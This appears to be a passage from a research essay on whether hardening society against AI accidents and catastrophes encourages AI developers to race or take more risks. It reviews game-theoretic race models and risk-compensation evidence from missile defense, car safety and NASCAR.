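Hardening works in the opposite direction on a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival. Such a developer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium": if it deploys, the rival's more dangerous system won't come first. Its threshold is

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

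where π_self is the chance it gives its own AI of being aligned and π_rival the chance it gives the rival's. Suppose it puts these at 80 and 79 percent. With damage of 100, the one-point difference is worth 1, which covers the entire cost of deploying, and the threshold falls to zero. If hardening halves the damage, the threshold rises to 0.625. A smaller catastrophe gives the developer less reason to rush.

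Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this motive. A developer that thought its rival was safer would react the opposite way. If the two percentages were swapped, halving the damage would lower its threshold from about 2.5 to 1.9. But few developers are likely to describe themselves as the more dangerous competitor.

Liability also prevents the cancellation, because a developer pays only for a disaster it causes. Tan proposes that developers set money aside before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Hardening would reduce ordinary damages, which depend on how much harm occurs, but not a sum that a regulator had fixed in advance.

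Tan does not work through ordinary damages, but they can replace the fixed sum in his formula. If the developer must pay for half of a harm of 100, its threshold rises from 1.25 to 13.75. If hardening then halves the harm, the developer would owe 25 instead of 50, and the threshold falls to 7.5. Hardening therefore weakens this kind of liability as a restraint. Tan's equation arguably fits ordinary damages better than his own proposal, because in the equation the developer loses the money only if its AI is misaligned. In his text, the developer would forfeit the money for deploying without a certificate, whether or not any harm followed.

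Hardening could help a regulator who kept liability fixed as the damage fell. In Tan's model, liability must be twice the damage to align the race with the players' joint interest, and Tan acknowledges that no one could set aside that much against global ruin. Halving the damage from 100 to 50 would lower the required liability from 200 to 100.

### When less danger tips firms toward racing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Later that month, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that firms that care only about profit might do this without government intervention, but only if the danger is great enough.

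In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. The highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this level could stand for the state of alignment research or for how well prepared institutions are, so it can also represent hardening. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below it. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

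Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, profits therefore grow at α − β. If both instead keep to the safe level, which rises at a fraction g of the maximum speed, profits grow at only g(α − β). When the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the safe level, pacing together pays at least as much as racing together if

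hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Suppose profits grow by 5 percent a year when both firms race, and the safe level rises at 40 percent of the maximum speed. Pacing lowers profit growth by 3 percentage points, so the firms do better by racing only if the hazard is below 0.03 a year. Hardening that cuts the hazard from 0.04 to 0.02 therefore makes racing the better choice. With a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 times a firm's current annual profit at either hazard, while racing is worth 11.1 times that profit before hardening and 14.3 times afterward.

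Preferring to pace together does not guarantee that firms will do it. A firm that expects its rival to race come what may could still decide to race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when firms start level with each other at the safe level, the cutoff above is also where lasting joint pacing becomes possible. Racing stops being an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior that neither firm would want to leave on its own, only above a stricter cutoff, (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, the firms might settle into either pattern. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, the example works out as follows:

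| Hazard per year | Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing possible from | Racing ruled out above | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.048 | Pacing or racing |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.048 | Racing |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.016 | Pacing |

Hardening that lowers the annual hazard of racing from 0.04 to 0.02 can do harm only if the firms were pacing or would later have started to. Firms that were pacing faced no danger, and if they switched to racing at the lower hazard, they would face an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years. If the firms were already racing and would have continued, hardening would cut their ten-year risk from 33 to 18 percent.

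Even a smaller cut in the hazard can make pacing fragile, because firms may be able to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose rival sees its progress only when it releases a product. A longer delay before release lets the firm build a larger lead before the rival responds. By their formula, the longest delay that pacing can survive in the example is almost ten years when the hazard is 0.04, about four years at 0.035, and less than nine months at 0.031. Hardening that brings the hazard close to the cutoff therefore makes it more important for firms to see what their rivals are building. One remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest is for outside evaluators to work inside the companies and track progress before release.

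### Danger today and the growth of what is safe

In the last row of the table, hardening has the opposite effect. The hazard above the safe level is still only 0.02, but the safe level now rises at 80 percent of the maximum speed instead of 40 percent. Pacing therefore reduces the firms' growth by only 1 percentage point, which makes it attractive even though the danger is low.

Hardening can therefore affect the race in two ways. It can make capabilities that society cannot yet safely handle less dangerous, which weakens firms' reason to hold back. Or it can make the range of safe capabilities grow faster, so that firms give up less by holding back. Many measures would do both. In the example, a program that cut the hazard from 0.04 to 0.02 would leave pacing at least as profitable as racing if it also raised the speed of safety progress from 40 to 60 percent of the maximum.

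A single improvement in defenses raises the safe level once, while a lasting increase in the speed of improvement keeps it rising faster. Suppose engineers repair every known flaw in a power grid's software. Firms at or near the safe level can then advance for a while without danger, but when they catch up, they face the same choice as before. If the engineers instead build a system that keeps finding and repairing flaws as AI models get better at exploiting them, the safe level keeps rising faster, and firms continue to lose little by keeping to its pace.

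A one-time jump in safety can still help if firms are already above the safe level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader far above that level will keep racing even when its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. A leader only slightly above it may pause, and a large enough jump could bring a leader that close.

Faster safety progress does not always end racing. In the example, the hazard is the same everywhere above the safe level. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows steadily as firms go further past that level, a race can sustain itself even when safety advances at nearly the maximum speed. This is because each firm expects the other to keep going, and the slowly rising danger is not enough to make it stop alone.

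Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so the firms in their model can't invest in it. This would be a serious omission in a model of safety research within AI companies, but it matters less for hardening, which governments, hospitals and software makers can do whether or not AI developers help.

### Why the models disagree about restraint

In Tan's model, a developer that holds back does not reduce the danger, because its rival deploys an equally risky system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back can reduce it. A leader that slows down keeps the most advanced AI closer to the safe level until the other firm catches up, and if that firm then slows down too, the danger can disappear for good. Restraint therefore has some benefit for a firm, and the benefit is larger when the hazard is higher.

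Their models may also describe different stages of a race. Tan's player faces a single, final deployment that gives the winner everything. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits as long as no disaster happens, can pause and restart, and can respond to each other. If AI development is a long commercial competition that ends with a decisive breakthrough, a lower hazard could encourage racing in the early years and make no difference at the end.

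Abraham and colleagues model a decision made before the race begins. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline approach to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to get AGI first, but the other also gains something from using it. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the perceived risk is higher, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Hardening that lowered the perceived risk would push them toward acceleration. A government that overrated its country's defenses could also accelerate, because the result depends on perceptions. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, too, adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to a model of rivalry could create conditions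 for countries to cooperate.

Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. He argues that they ask whether countries will start a race, while he asks what players will do given that a rival is accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but players may still show restraint after a race has begun. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can start out racing and later slow down.

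*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) falls between these positions. It models three AI companies whose research adds to a shared danger. If one company almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three adopted the same limit. In this model, contrary to Tan, one company's restraint reduces the danger, but the others only partly follow it.

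The effect of hardening on a race therefore depends partly on conditions largely unrelated to it, such as whether rivals can see a pause and respond in time. If they can't, developers would show little restraint even without hardening. Hardening reduces restraint most when fear would have kept rivals cooperating and hardening lowers the danger below the level needed to sustain that cooperation.

### How far firms go before they stop

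*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines how far a race goes before it ends. In its model, two firms can stop developing AI but can't start again, and only further development creates danger. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits from what they have built and face no more risk.

A firm level with its rival wants to continue as long as its profit would grow at a rate higher than the hazard rate if the rival stood still. When firms can observe each other perfectly, none goes beyond the point where the two rates are equal, though they may stop earlier. Lowering the hazard rate moves this limit further out.

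In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing market. Suppose continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms continue to the limit, they stop after about 3.5 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.8. By then the chance of a disaster is 78 percent. If hardening halves the hazard at every level of capability, stopping at the same point would lower that chance to 53 percent. But the firms now continue for about 5.2 units of time, until the hazard again reaches 0.8, and the chance rises to 83 percent.

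These percentages follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the limit, though the paper does not report them. This is an extreme form of risk compensation, in which the extra risk more than cancels the protection. The firms accept the same level of hazard as before, and because the hazard starts lower, they take longer to reach that level. This would happen even without rivalry. If the two firms split the market equally whatever they did, their profits would grow at 0.3 and they would stop much sooner, but halving the hazard would still raise the chance of disaster from 22 to 39 percent.

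The result depends on profit rising at a constant rate with capability. In another example in the paper, profits level off. In its simplest version, the hazard stays constant as the technology advances, and the first units of capability add to profit at a rate of 2, with later units adding steadily less. Halving the hazard from 1 to 0.5 leaves the chance of disaster at 50 percent, but halving it again to 0.25 lowers the chance to about 41 percent. Firms still develop more capability after the second halving, but each further unit adds less profit, so they stop before the extra risk fully offsets the lower hazard.

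Stafford and colleagues' finding that investment in safety can raise overall risk therefore holds under some assumptions but not others. Depending on how profits and dangers grow with capability in the model, the protection can fail completely or remain mostly intact. Nobody has measured those relationships well enough to know which assumptions are right.

### A calibrated estimate of the extra racing

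Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a published scenario as the starting point for quantifying the race. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

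The 18 months and 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and only the second pair of figures is a result. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, that the available computing power doubles every six months, and that half of the value at stake goes to whoever wins the commercial contest. Gan then sets the importance of arriving early so that the companies choose to use that half for research. Under the common rule, they would use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for research, and much of the remaining progress would come from growth in the total supply. The companies' payoff leaves out the income and benefits from serving customers in the meantime, which might make such a long wait less appealing.

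The companies race because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its research adds for all three. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the period would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Removing the contest in this way eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the companies already had to count all of the danger they add, removing the contest would eliminate only 39 percent of the difference. The average is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 percent of the difference, depending on the order, and 44 percent on average.

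Gan also tests what happens when safety research becomes more productive, so that each month of it removes more danger. If productivity rose by a quarter and the companies kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

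A uniform reduction in danger resembles hardening more closely than better safety research does, and Gan's figures allow a rough calculation of its effect. In the original race, the companies accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Halving the danger at every stage also halves how much a month of delay reduces the hazard, so the companies would speed up until research took 95 percent of their computing power, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe would be about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent at the old pace, so the faster race would cancel a little more than a quarter of the protection.

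The effect is limited partly because the companies are already moving fast. Going from 50 to 95 percent shortens the period only from 18 months to about 15. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* have no such limit because they choose how far to go and can always go further. Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If companies could then go on to something more dangerous, the partial compensation in Gan's model might grow.

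A common rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe far more than faster safety research alone. If every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent if they raced and 4 percent if they followed a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns safety controls and audits, to leave the companies' incentive to hurry almost unchanged.

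Surprisingly, Gan's model suggests that open publication could slow the race. If every company published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research created, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Bernardi and colleagues argued that adapting society to AI would make openly released models less harmful, so hardening might make this kind of openness easier to accept. Actual publication is far from Gan's ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

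### Whose losses enter the decision

The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Gan's companies likewise consider only their own losses. In these models, a measure that protects the public but not the firms' profits therefore doesn't change the risk to the firms, so it doesn't change how fast they race.

Suppose an AI system causes a long blackout and the government responds by shutting down the AI industry. Backup generators in hospitals would save patients, but the firms would still lose everything. Security that prevented the blackout would protect both patients and profits, and this kind of hardening could make firms less careful. A government could offset the effect by shutting firms down after smaller incidents, or credibly threatening to. The risk to firms would then stay high while the risk to the public fell. This would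 be hard to do with a firm the government considered essential to national security.

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also counted losses to the rest of society. Such firms would be more restrained to begin with, but hardening would affect their decisions more directly. The same is true when governments set the pace of development. Abraham and colleagues model countries as the players, and Tan has the United States and China in mind. A government that takes its citizens' safety seriously would count every life that hardening could save, and might accept a faster race as a result.

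## Accidents: how much extra risk-taking would cancel the protection

A nuclear first strike happens only if a leader orders it, but an accident can happen without anyone choosing it. A company might release an AI system that it believes is safe, and an undetected fault might cause the system to shut down part of a power grid. Backup generators would keep hospitals running whether or not the company had thought about them.

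Protection directly lowers the expected harm from accidents. It can backfire only if it makes people less careful, for instance if developers test less because they expect their mistakes to do less damage. The emboldening argument therefore depends on how much less careful people would have to become to cancel this benefit.

### The break-even rule

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an accident that would do damage of 100, so the expected loss is 5. If hardening reduces the damage by 40 percent, to 60, the expected loss falls to 3. It returns to 5 only if the chance of an accident rises to 8.3 percent. In general, if hardening removes a fraction h of the damage, the chance of an accident must rise by a factor of

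1 / (1 − h)

to cancel the protection.

If hardening removes a tenth of the damage, an 11 percent rise in the chance of an accident would cancel the protection. If it removes half, the chance would have to double, and if it removes 90 percent, the chance would have to rise tenfold. A smaller rise cancels only part of the protection. In the example, if the chance rose from 5 to 6 percent, the expected loss would be 3.6, and society would keep 70 percent of the benefit.

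Sometimes no amount of carelessness could cancel the protection against a single accident. If an accident has a 30 percent chance of happening and hardening removes 80 percent of the damage, the chance would have to rise to an impossible 150 percent to cancel the benefit. But the number of accidents has no such limit, because developers could release more systems and each could fail.

The same rule applies to hardening that prevents some mistakes from causing any harm. If more secure software blocks 40 percent of the faults that would otherwise damage a power grid, developers would have to produce two-thirds more faults before the grid suffered as much damage as it did without the software.

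### When hardening does not reach the worst outcome

The margin can be much smaller if some accidents are too severe for hardening to help. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 10 that society can contain, and a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 that it can't. These numbers are only illustrative. The containable accident adds 1 to the expected loss and the uncontainable one adds 10, for a total of 11.

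If hardening halves the containable loss, the total falls only from 11 to 10.5. A 4.8 percent increase in both probabilities, from 10 to 10.48 percent and from 1 to 1.048 percent, would bring it back to 11. Changes that small would be very hard to notice.

Halving the damage normally leaves room for the probability to double. Here it doesn't, because hardening reaches only one-eleventh of the expected loss. If s is the share of the expected loss that hardening can reach, the probabilities must rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − hs) to cancel the protection. The result is very sensitive to the chance of the worst outcome:

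| Chance of the uncontainable loss | Expected loss before hardening | Expected loss after hardening | Rise in both probabilities that cancels the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 83% |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

Two people who agree on how developers will respond to hardening could therefore still disagree about whether hardening is worthwhile, because one thinks an uncontainable disaster is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

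The table also assumes that carelessness raises both probabilities in the same proportion. If developers respond by testing customer-service chatbots less, perhaps only the containable accident becomes more likely, and its probability would have to double to cancel the protection. If they instead train a far more capable system that they would otherwise have held back, the uncontainable outcome may account for most of the extra risk, and a rise in its probability from 1 to 1.05 percent would be enough to cancel the protection.

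Hardening might also make the worst outcome less likely, since some uncontainable disasters could begin as smaller ones that nobody stopped in time. Lowering the chance of the uncontainable loss by a tenth would reduce the expected loss by 1, as much as eliminating every containable accident. A measure that makes the worst outcome even slightly less likely can therefore offset more carelessness than one that works very well but only against containable accidents.

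### Defenses against an accidental launch

The Cold War debate also covered accidents. In January 1988 Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the Defense Department to consider a system that could stop a missile launched by mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Seeks Safeguard Against Accidental Launches*, radars would spot the missile and ground-based interceptors would destroy it. Defense companies soon proposed versions costing between $4 billion and $12 billion. Nunn was not enthusiastic about large defenses, and the Los Angeles Times' *In Too Deep* notes that he was also criticizing Star Wars, Reagan's plan for a shield in space.

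The claim that defenses embolden an attacker is a weak objection to a defense against accidental launches, because a crew that launches by mistake isn't weighing gains against losses. Soviet commanders might still have become less careful with their missiles. But since the interceptors would have protected American cities rather than Soviet ones, the commanders would have had a reason to relax only if they had feared American retaliation for an accident and thought the interceptors made retaliation less likely. AI developers are in a similar position when hardening mainly protects other people.

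Nunn's critics mostly objected to the system's other possible effects. Only one of three plans from defense companies complied with the ABM Treaty, which by then allowed one defended site with at most 100 interceptors. Officials at Lockheed, one of the companies, said such a small system would leave large parts of the country undefended. It would also do little against a salvo from a Soviet submarine near the coast, which some considered the most likely kind of accident. Covering the whole country might have taken five sites, and the Soviet Union would have wanted to cover its larger territory too. Pike, who had criticized Reagan's shield, found it hard to imagine what would remain of the treaty.

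Representative Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat, feared that the plan would become the "camel's nose under the tent" for Star Wars. Some conservative Republicans welcomed it for much the same reason, seeing it as a way to get past the treaty. Peter Zimmerman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace supported Nunn's idea but wanted Congress to impose strict limits so that the Pentagon couldn't use it to promote larger systems.

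These objections come from the first-strike argument, not from a worry about carelessness. Interceptors that can stop a salvo fired by mistake can also stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. *Nunn's Right—Let's Defend*, an opinion article in Reason supporting the plan, complained that liberals thought any defense would upset the balance of terror, while conservative critics thought the plan was too limited to do any good.

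Others doubted the protection would be worth its price. One critic, in the Los Angeles Times' *‘In Too Deep’ on Weapons*, noted that the interceptors would stop only ballistic missiles, not weapons delivered by aircraft or terrorists. The United States had already deployed the Safeguard missile defense in North Dakota in 1974 and dismantled it in 1976, after spending more than $7 billion.

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected Reagan's program toward a plan called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, or GPALS. The plan covered small deliberate attacks as well as accidental and unauthorized launches, so its supporters could not avoid the first-strike argument by saying it was only for accidents.

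Nunn also looked for ways to make accidents less likely. In 1990 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each conduct a "fail-safe review" of their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launches, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. *Strategic Weapons* (Cole 2001) reports that by 2001 he wanted nuclear states to install self-destruct devices on their own missiles, which he thought would stop such launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defense. A government could then destroy a missile that a renegade officer had fired, but it would gain no protection from an enemy's missiles. An enemy who stole the self-destruct command could also use it to stop a deliberate strike.

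Most hardening against AI is more like the self-destruct device than the interceptor. A hospital generator limits the harm from an AI accident but does little to help anyone survive nuclear retaliation. The remaining concern is carelessness, and researchers can measure whether people become careless enough to cancel the protection.

### Car safety and careless driving

When Trammell wrote *Notes on risk compensation*, he knew of no attempt to measure risk compensation in AI or other areas that might threaten humanity's survival. The best-known evidence comes from cars.

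Peltzman's 1975 study used national data to examine American car safety rules introduced in the 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. He tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash.

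If Peltzman was right, people inside the cars kept some of the protection, while people outside were put in more danger. Hardening could have a similar effect if one country secures its power grid, developers take more risks as a result, and an accident harms another country that has not secured its own. But hardening is more like a barrier that protects people on the sidewalk than a seatbelt that protects the driver, and a barrier gives the driver less reason to speed than a seatbelt does.

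Like many later studies, Peltzman's relied on national totals, which don't show which drivers had the safer cars or how those drivers behaved. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to solve this problem by studying individuals. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were spreading. About 270 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag in those years, and about as many switched to one with antilock brakes.

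A careful driver who buys an airbag would probably have had fewer accidents anyway, so Winston and colleagues modeled the choice to buy the devices together with the accidents, instead of simply comparing drivers with and without them. Safety-conscious drivers were indeed more likely to buy the devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, which the economists took as a sign that drivers had given up the extra safety in exchange for faster trips.

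The data support that conclusion only weakly. The sample contained 16 accidents that caused an evident injury or worse. The central estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by about 20 percent, but the standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a cut of almost 70 percent to a rise of almost 30 percent. It is also unclear what forecast to compare this estimate with. In one passage, Winston and colleagues report that government engineers expected early airbags to reduce the probability of an injury by 20 percent, which would mean that drivers offset none of the benefit. In a footnote, they give the forecast as up to 40 percent for evident injuries or worse, which would mean that drivers offset half. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a partial or a complete offset.

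Winston and colleagues cite more direct evidence of a change in behavior, from research in which taxi drivers followed other vehicles more closely when they had antilock brakes. But the shorter gap doesn't show how much of the safety gain remains.

Experts also summarize the older research differently. Winston and colleagues write that most tests had found some offset, but that two other researchers considered the hypothesis repeatedly refuted. Trammell acknowledges that many studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. He still thinks some compensation must exist, because drivers would obviously be more careful if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

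*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston 2026), written two decades after the airbag study by two of the same researchers, argues that the most common methods can't measure the effect of safety equipment on real roads. Crash tests suggest that seatbelts reduce the risk of death by 45 percent, but they leave out any change in how people drive. Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed. If seatbelts led some people to take more risks, or if careful people were more likely to wear them, a comparison of crash victims would miss part of the effect. Records of AI accidents have a similar gap, because they leave out cases where a developer skipped a test and no harm followed.

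Maheshri and Winston report that the rate of American traffic deaths fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, a total decline of about 94 percent. Better roads and policing contributed, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of safer cars. Still, such a large decline would be hard to explain if drivers had canceled every improvement by taking more risks.

Car insurance is a closer comparison for a developer that fears lawsuits, because it protects drivers from the cost of an accident without making the accident less harmful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory, and finds that insurance led to more traffic deaths. Unlike insurance, hardening that reduces what a developer might owe would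 also reduce the harm to victims.

### Evidence from stock car racing

Stock car racing avoids some of the problems with ordinary traffic data. In NASCAR, the main American stock car series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and every crash is recorded. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used these races to test whether safer cars led to riskier driving, and found strong support for the idea. Sobel told Insurance Journal that the researchers could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

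The blog post Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports Sobel and Nesbit's main estimate, based on races from 1972 to 1993, that a 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers and found that they too had more accidents as their cars became safer. The total number of injuries did not rise.

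By the break-even rule, accidents would have to increase by 11 percent to cancel a 10 percent reduction in the harm from each one. If 2 percent more reckless driving means 2 percent more accidents, drivers offset a little less than a fifth of the protection. According to the economics blog *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2014), a later study by Andrew Maness of 662 races from 1994 to 2013 found a larger response, with recklessness rising by as much as 3.8 percent for each 10 percent improvement in safety. On the same assumption, a 3.8 percent rise offsets about a third of the protection.

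Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one large change, the introduction of a head and neck restraint called the HANS device. Ross (2009) notes in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* that the earlier study by Sobel and Nesbit did not cover this change. Using results from individual races, Pope and Tollison found that the new rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a 2010 study of the restraint quoted by Econlib.

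Peltzman described the same pattern on public roads, and it resembles the calculation with the uncontainable loss. The restraint doesn't protect a mechanic standing beside the track, so every additional crash adds to the mechanic's risk. The average risk across everyone at the race could fall a lot while the people without the new protection became less safe.

A study of one rule also can't easily separate the rule's effect from those of other changes made around the same time. NASCAR introduced softer track barriers and a redesigned car during the years Maness studied, and he attributes a 3.6 percent increase in wrecked vehicles to all three measures together. According to Building Speed, the last deaths in the top three NASCAR series before 2015 occurred in 2001. Memory of those deaths may have made drivers more cautious for a while, which would hide some of their response to the new equipment.

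Racing drivers probably compensate more than most people because taking risks can win them a race, while it saves a commuter only a few minutes. AI developers in a close race also stand to gain a lot from taking risks, so NASCAR may be a better guide to their behavior than ordinary traffic. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a racing driver risks injury and the head of an AI company usually doesn't.

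### When the offset is partial, full or more than full

An offset of a fifth or a third leaves most of the protection in place. Trammell's model in *Notes on risk compensation* shows when the offset could be much larger. A single developer decides how capable an AI system to deploy. Let C be the system's capability and W the amount of safety work that other people have already done. In his main example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

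e^(−C/W)

where e is a constant of about 2.718. More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The developer multiplies the benefit by the chance of getting it and chooses the capability that makes the result as large as possible. The answer is C = W − k, or zero if that is negative.

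How much of the safety gain survives depends on k:

- If life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the offset is full. The developer doubles capability whenever safety work doubles, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37 percent.
- If life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and the offset is partial. The developer was already taking large risks and doesn't increase capability enough to cancel the extra safety.
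- If life without AI is better than a catastrophe, k is positive and the offset is more than full. Trammell considers this the most plausible case.

Aviation shows how the last case can happen. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Making planes safer at first led to more crashes because it made flying worthwhile. Further safety work then greatly lowered the chance of a crash on each flight.

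Trammell studies work that makes a catastrophe less likely. Some hardening instead makes the catastrophe less damaging, which in his model means a smaller k. His formula gives different results for the two kinds of protection, though he does not work out this comparison himself:

| Situation | k | W | Capability chosen | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 1 | 39% | 0.39 |
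| Twice as much safety work | 1 | 4 | 3 | 53% | 0.53 |
| Half as much damage | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 53% | 0.26 |

Doubling the safety work and halving the damage each raise the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 53 percent. But when hardening halves the damage, the chance would have to double to cancel the protection. It rises by only about a third, so the expected loss falls from 0.39 to 0.26. If the developer took no extra risk in response, the loss would fall to 0.20, so the extra risk-taking cancels about a third of the benefit.

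Limiting the damage can still backfire if the developer would otherwise not deploy at all. When k and W are both 2, there is no deployment and so no risk, but halving the damage makes deployment worthwhile and creates a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. These examples assume that the developer takes the full reduction in damage into account. If it ignored other people's losses, hardening that protected only them would leave k unchanged.

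The extreme results in this model depend on the assumption that more capability always benefits the developer, however much it already has. Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which halving the hazard made disaster more likely, relies on the same kind of unlimited gain. If something other than fear limits the developer, such as the state of the technology, added safety leads to less extra risk-taking. For example, if the developer at the starting point in the table can't raise capability above 1, doubling the safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 22 percent, with no offset from extra risk-taking.

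This helps explain why compensation varies between activities. An airline pilot who ignored safety could save passengers only a little time and money, so pilots barely change how they fly when planes become safer. A racing driver could gain a lot by going slightly faster, and fear of a crash is one of the main things stopping them. Trammell thinks measured offsets are usually incomplete, in part because people are often already close to the most they could gain from taking risks.

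People also take time to respond to a safety improvement, and until they do, risk is lower than it was before. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the roads felt more dangerous and insurance claims fell by 40 percent. According to Building Speed, claims returned to normal after six weeks, while deaths took about two years to do so. If people react to added safety at a similar speed, a study that ends after a few months may miss much of the offset. An AI company might adjust more slowly than drivers did, because it has to train and release a new system before it can use the extra safety.

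A developer responds to the safety it thinks it has, so Trammell advises preferring measures that reduce risk by more than people realize. He notes that an improvement to an AI system normally can't work unless the company knows about it and adopts it. Hardening has an advantage here because a hospital can install generators and a bank can repair its software without any AI developer noticing. A government that advertises its defenses to reassure the public gives up some of that advantage.

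*Notes on risk compensation* also recommends measures that make moderately capable systems much safer but don't do much for the safety of systems that developers are holding back out of fear. For hardening, this would favor protection against accidents that current systems could cause. But the calculation that includes the uncontainable loss favors measures that protect against the worst outcomes, which the most capable systems seem more likely to cause. A measure that helps only with ordinary accidents gives developers little new reason to take large risks, but leaves society with little protection if they take them anyway.

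### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people in a race respond when the danger to themselves changes. Pairs of participants recruited online played rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 bonus, and tied players split it.

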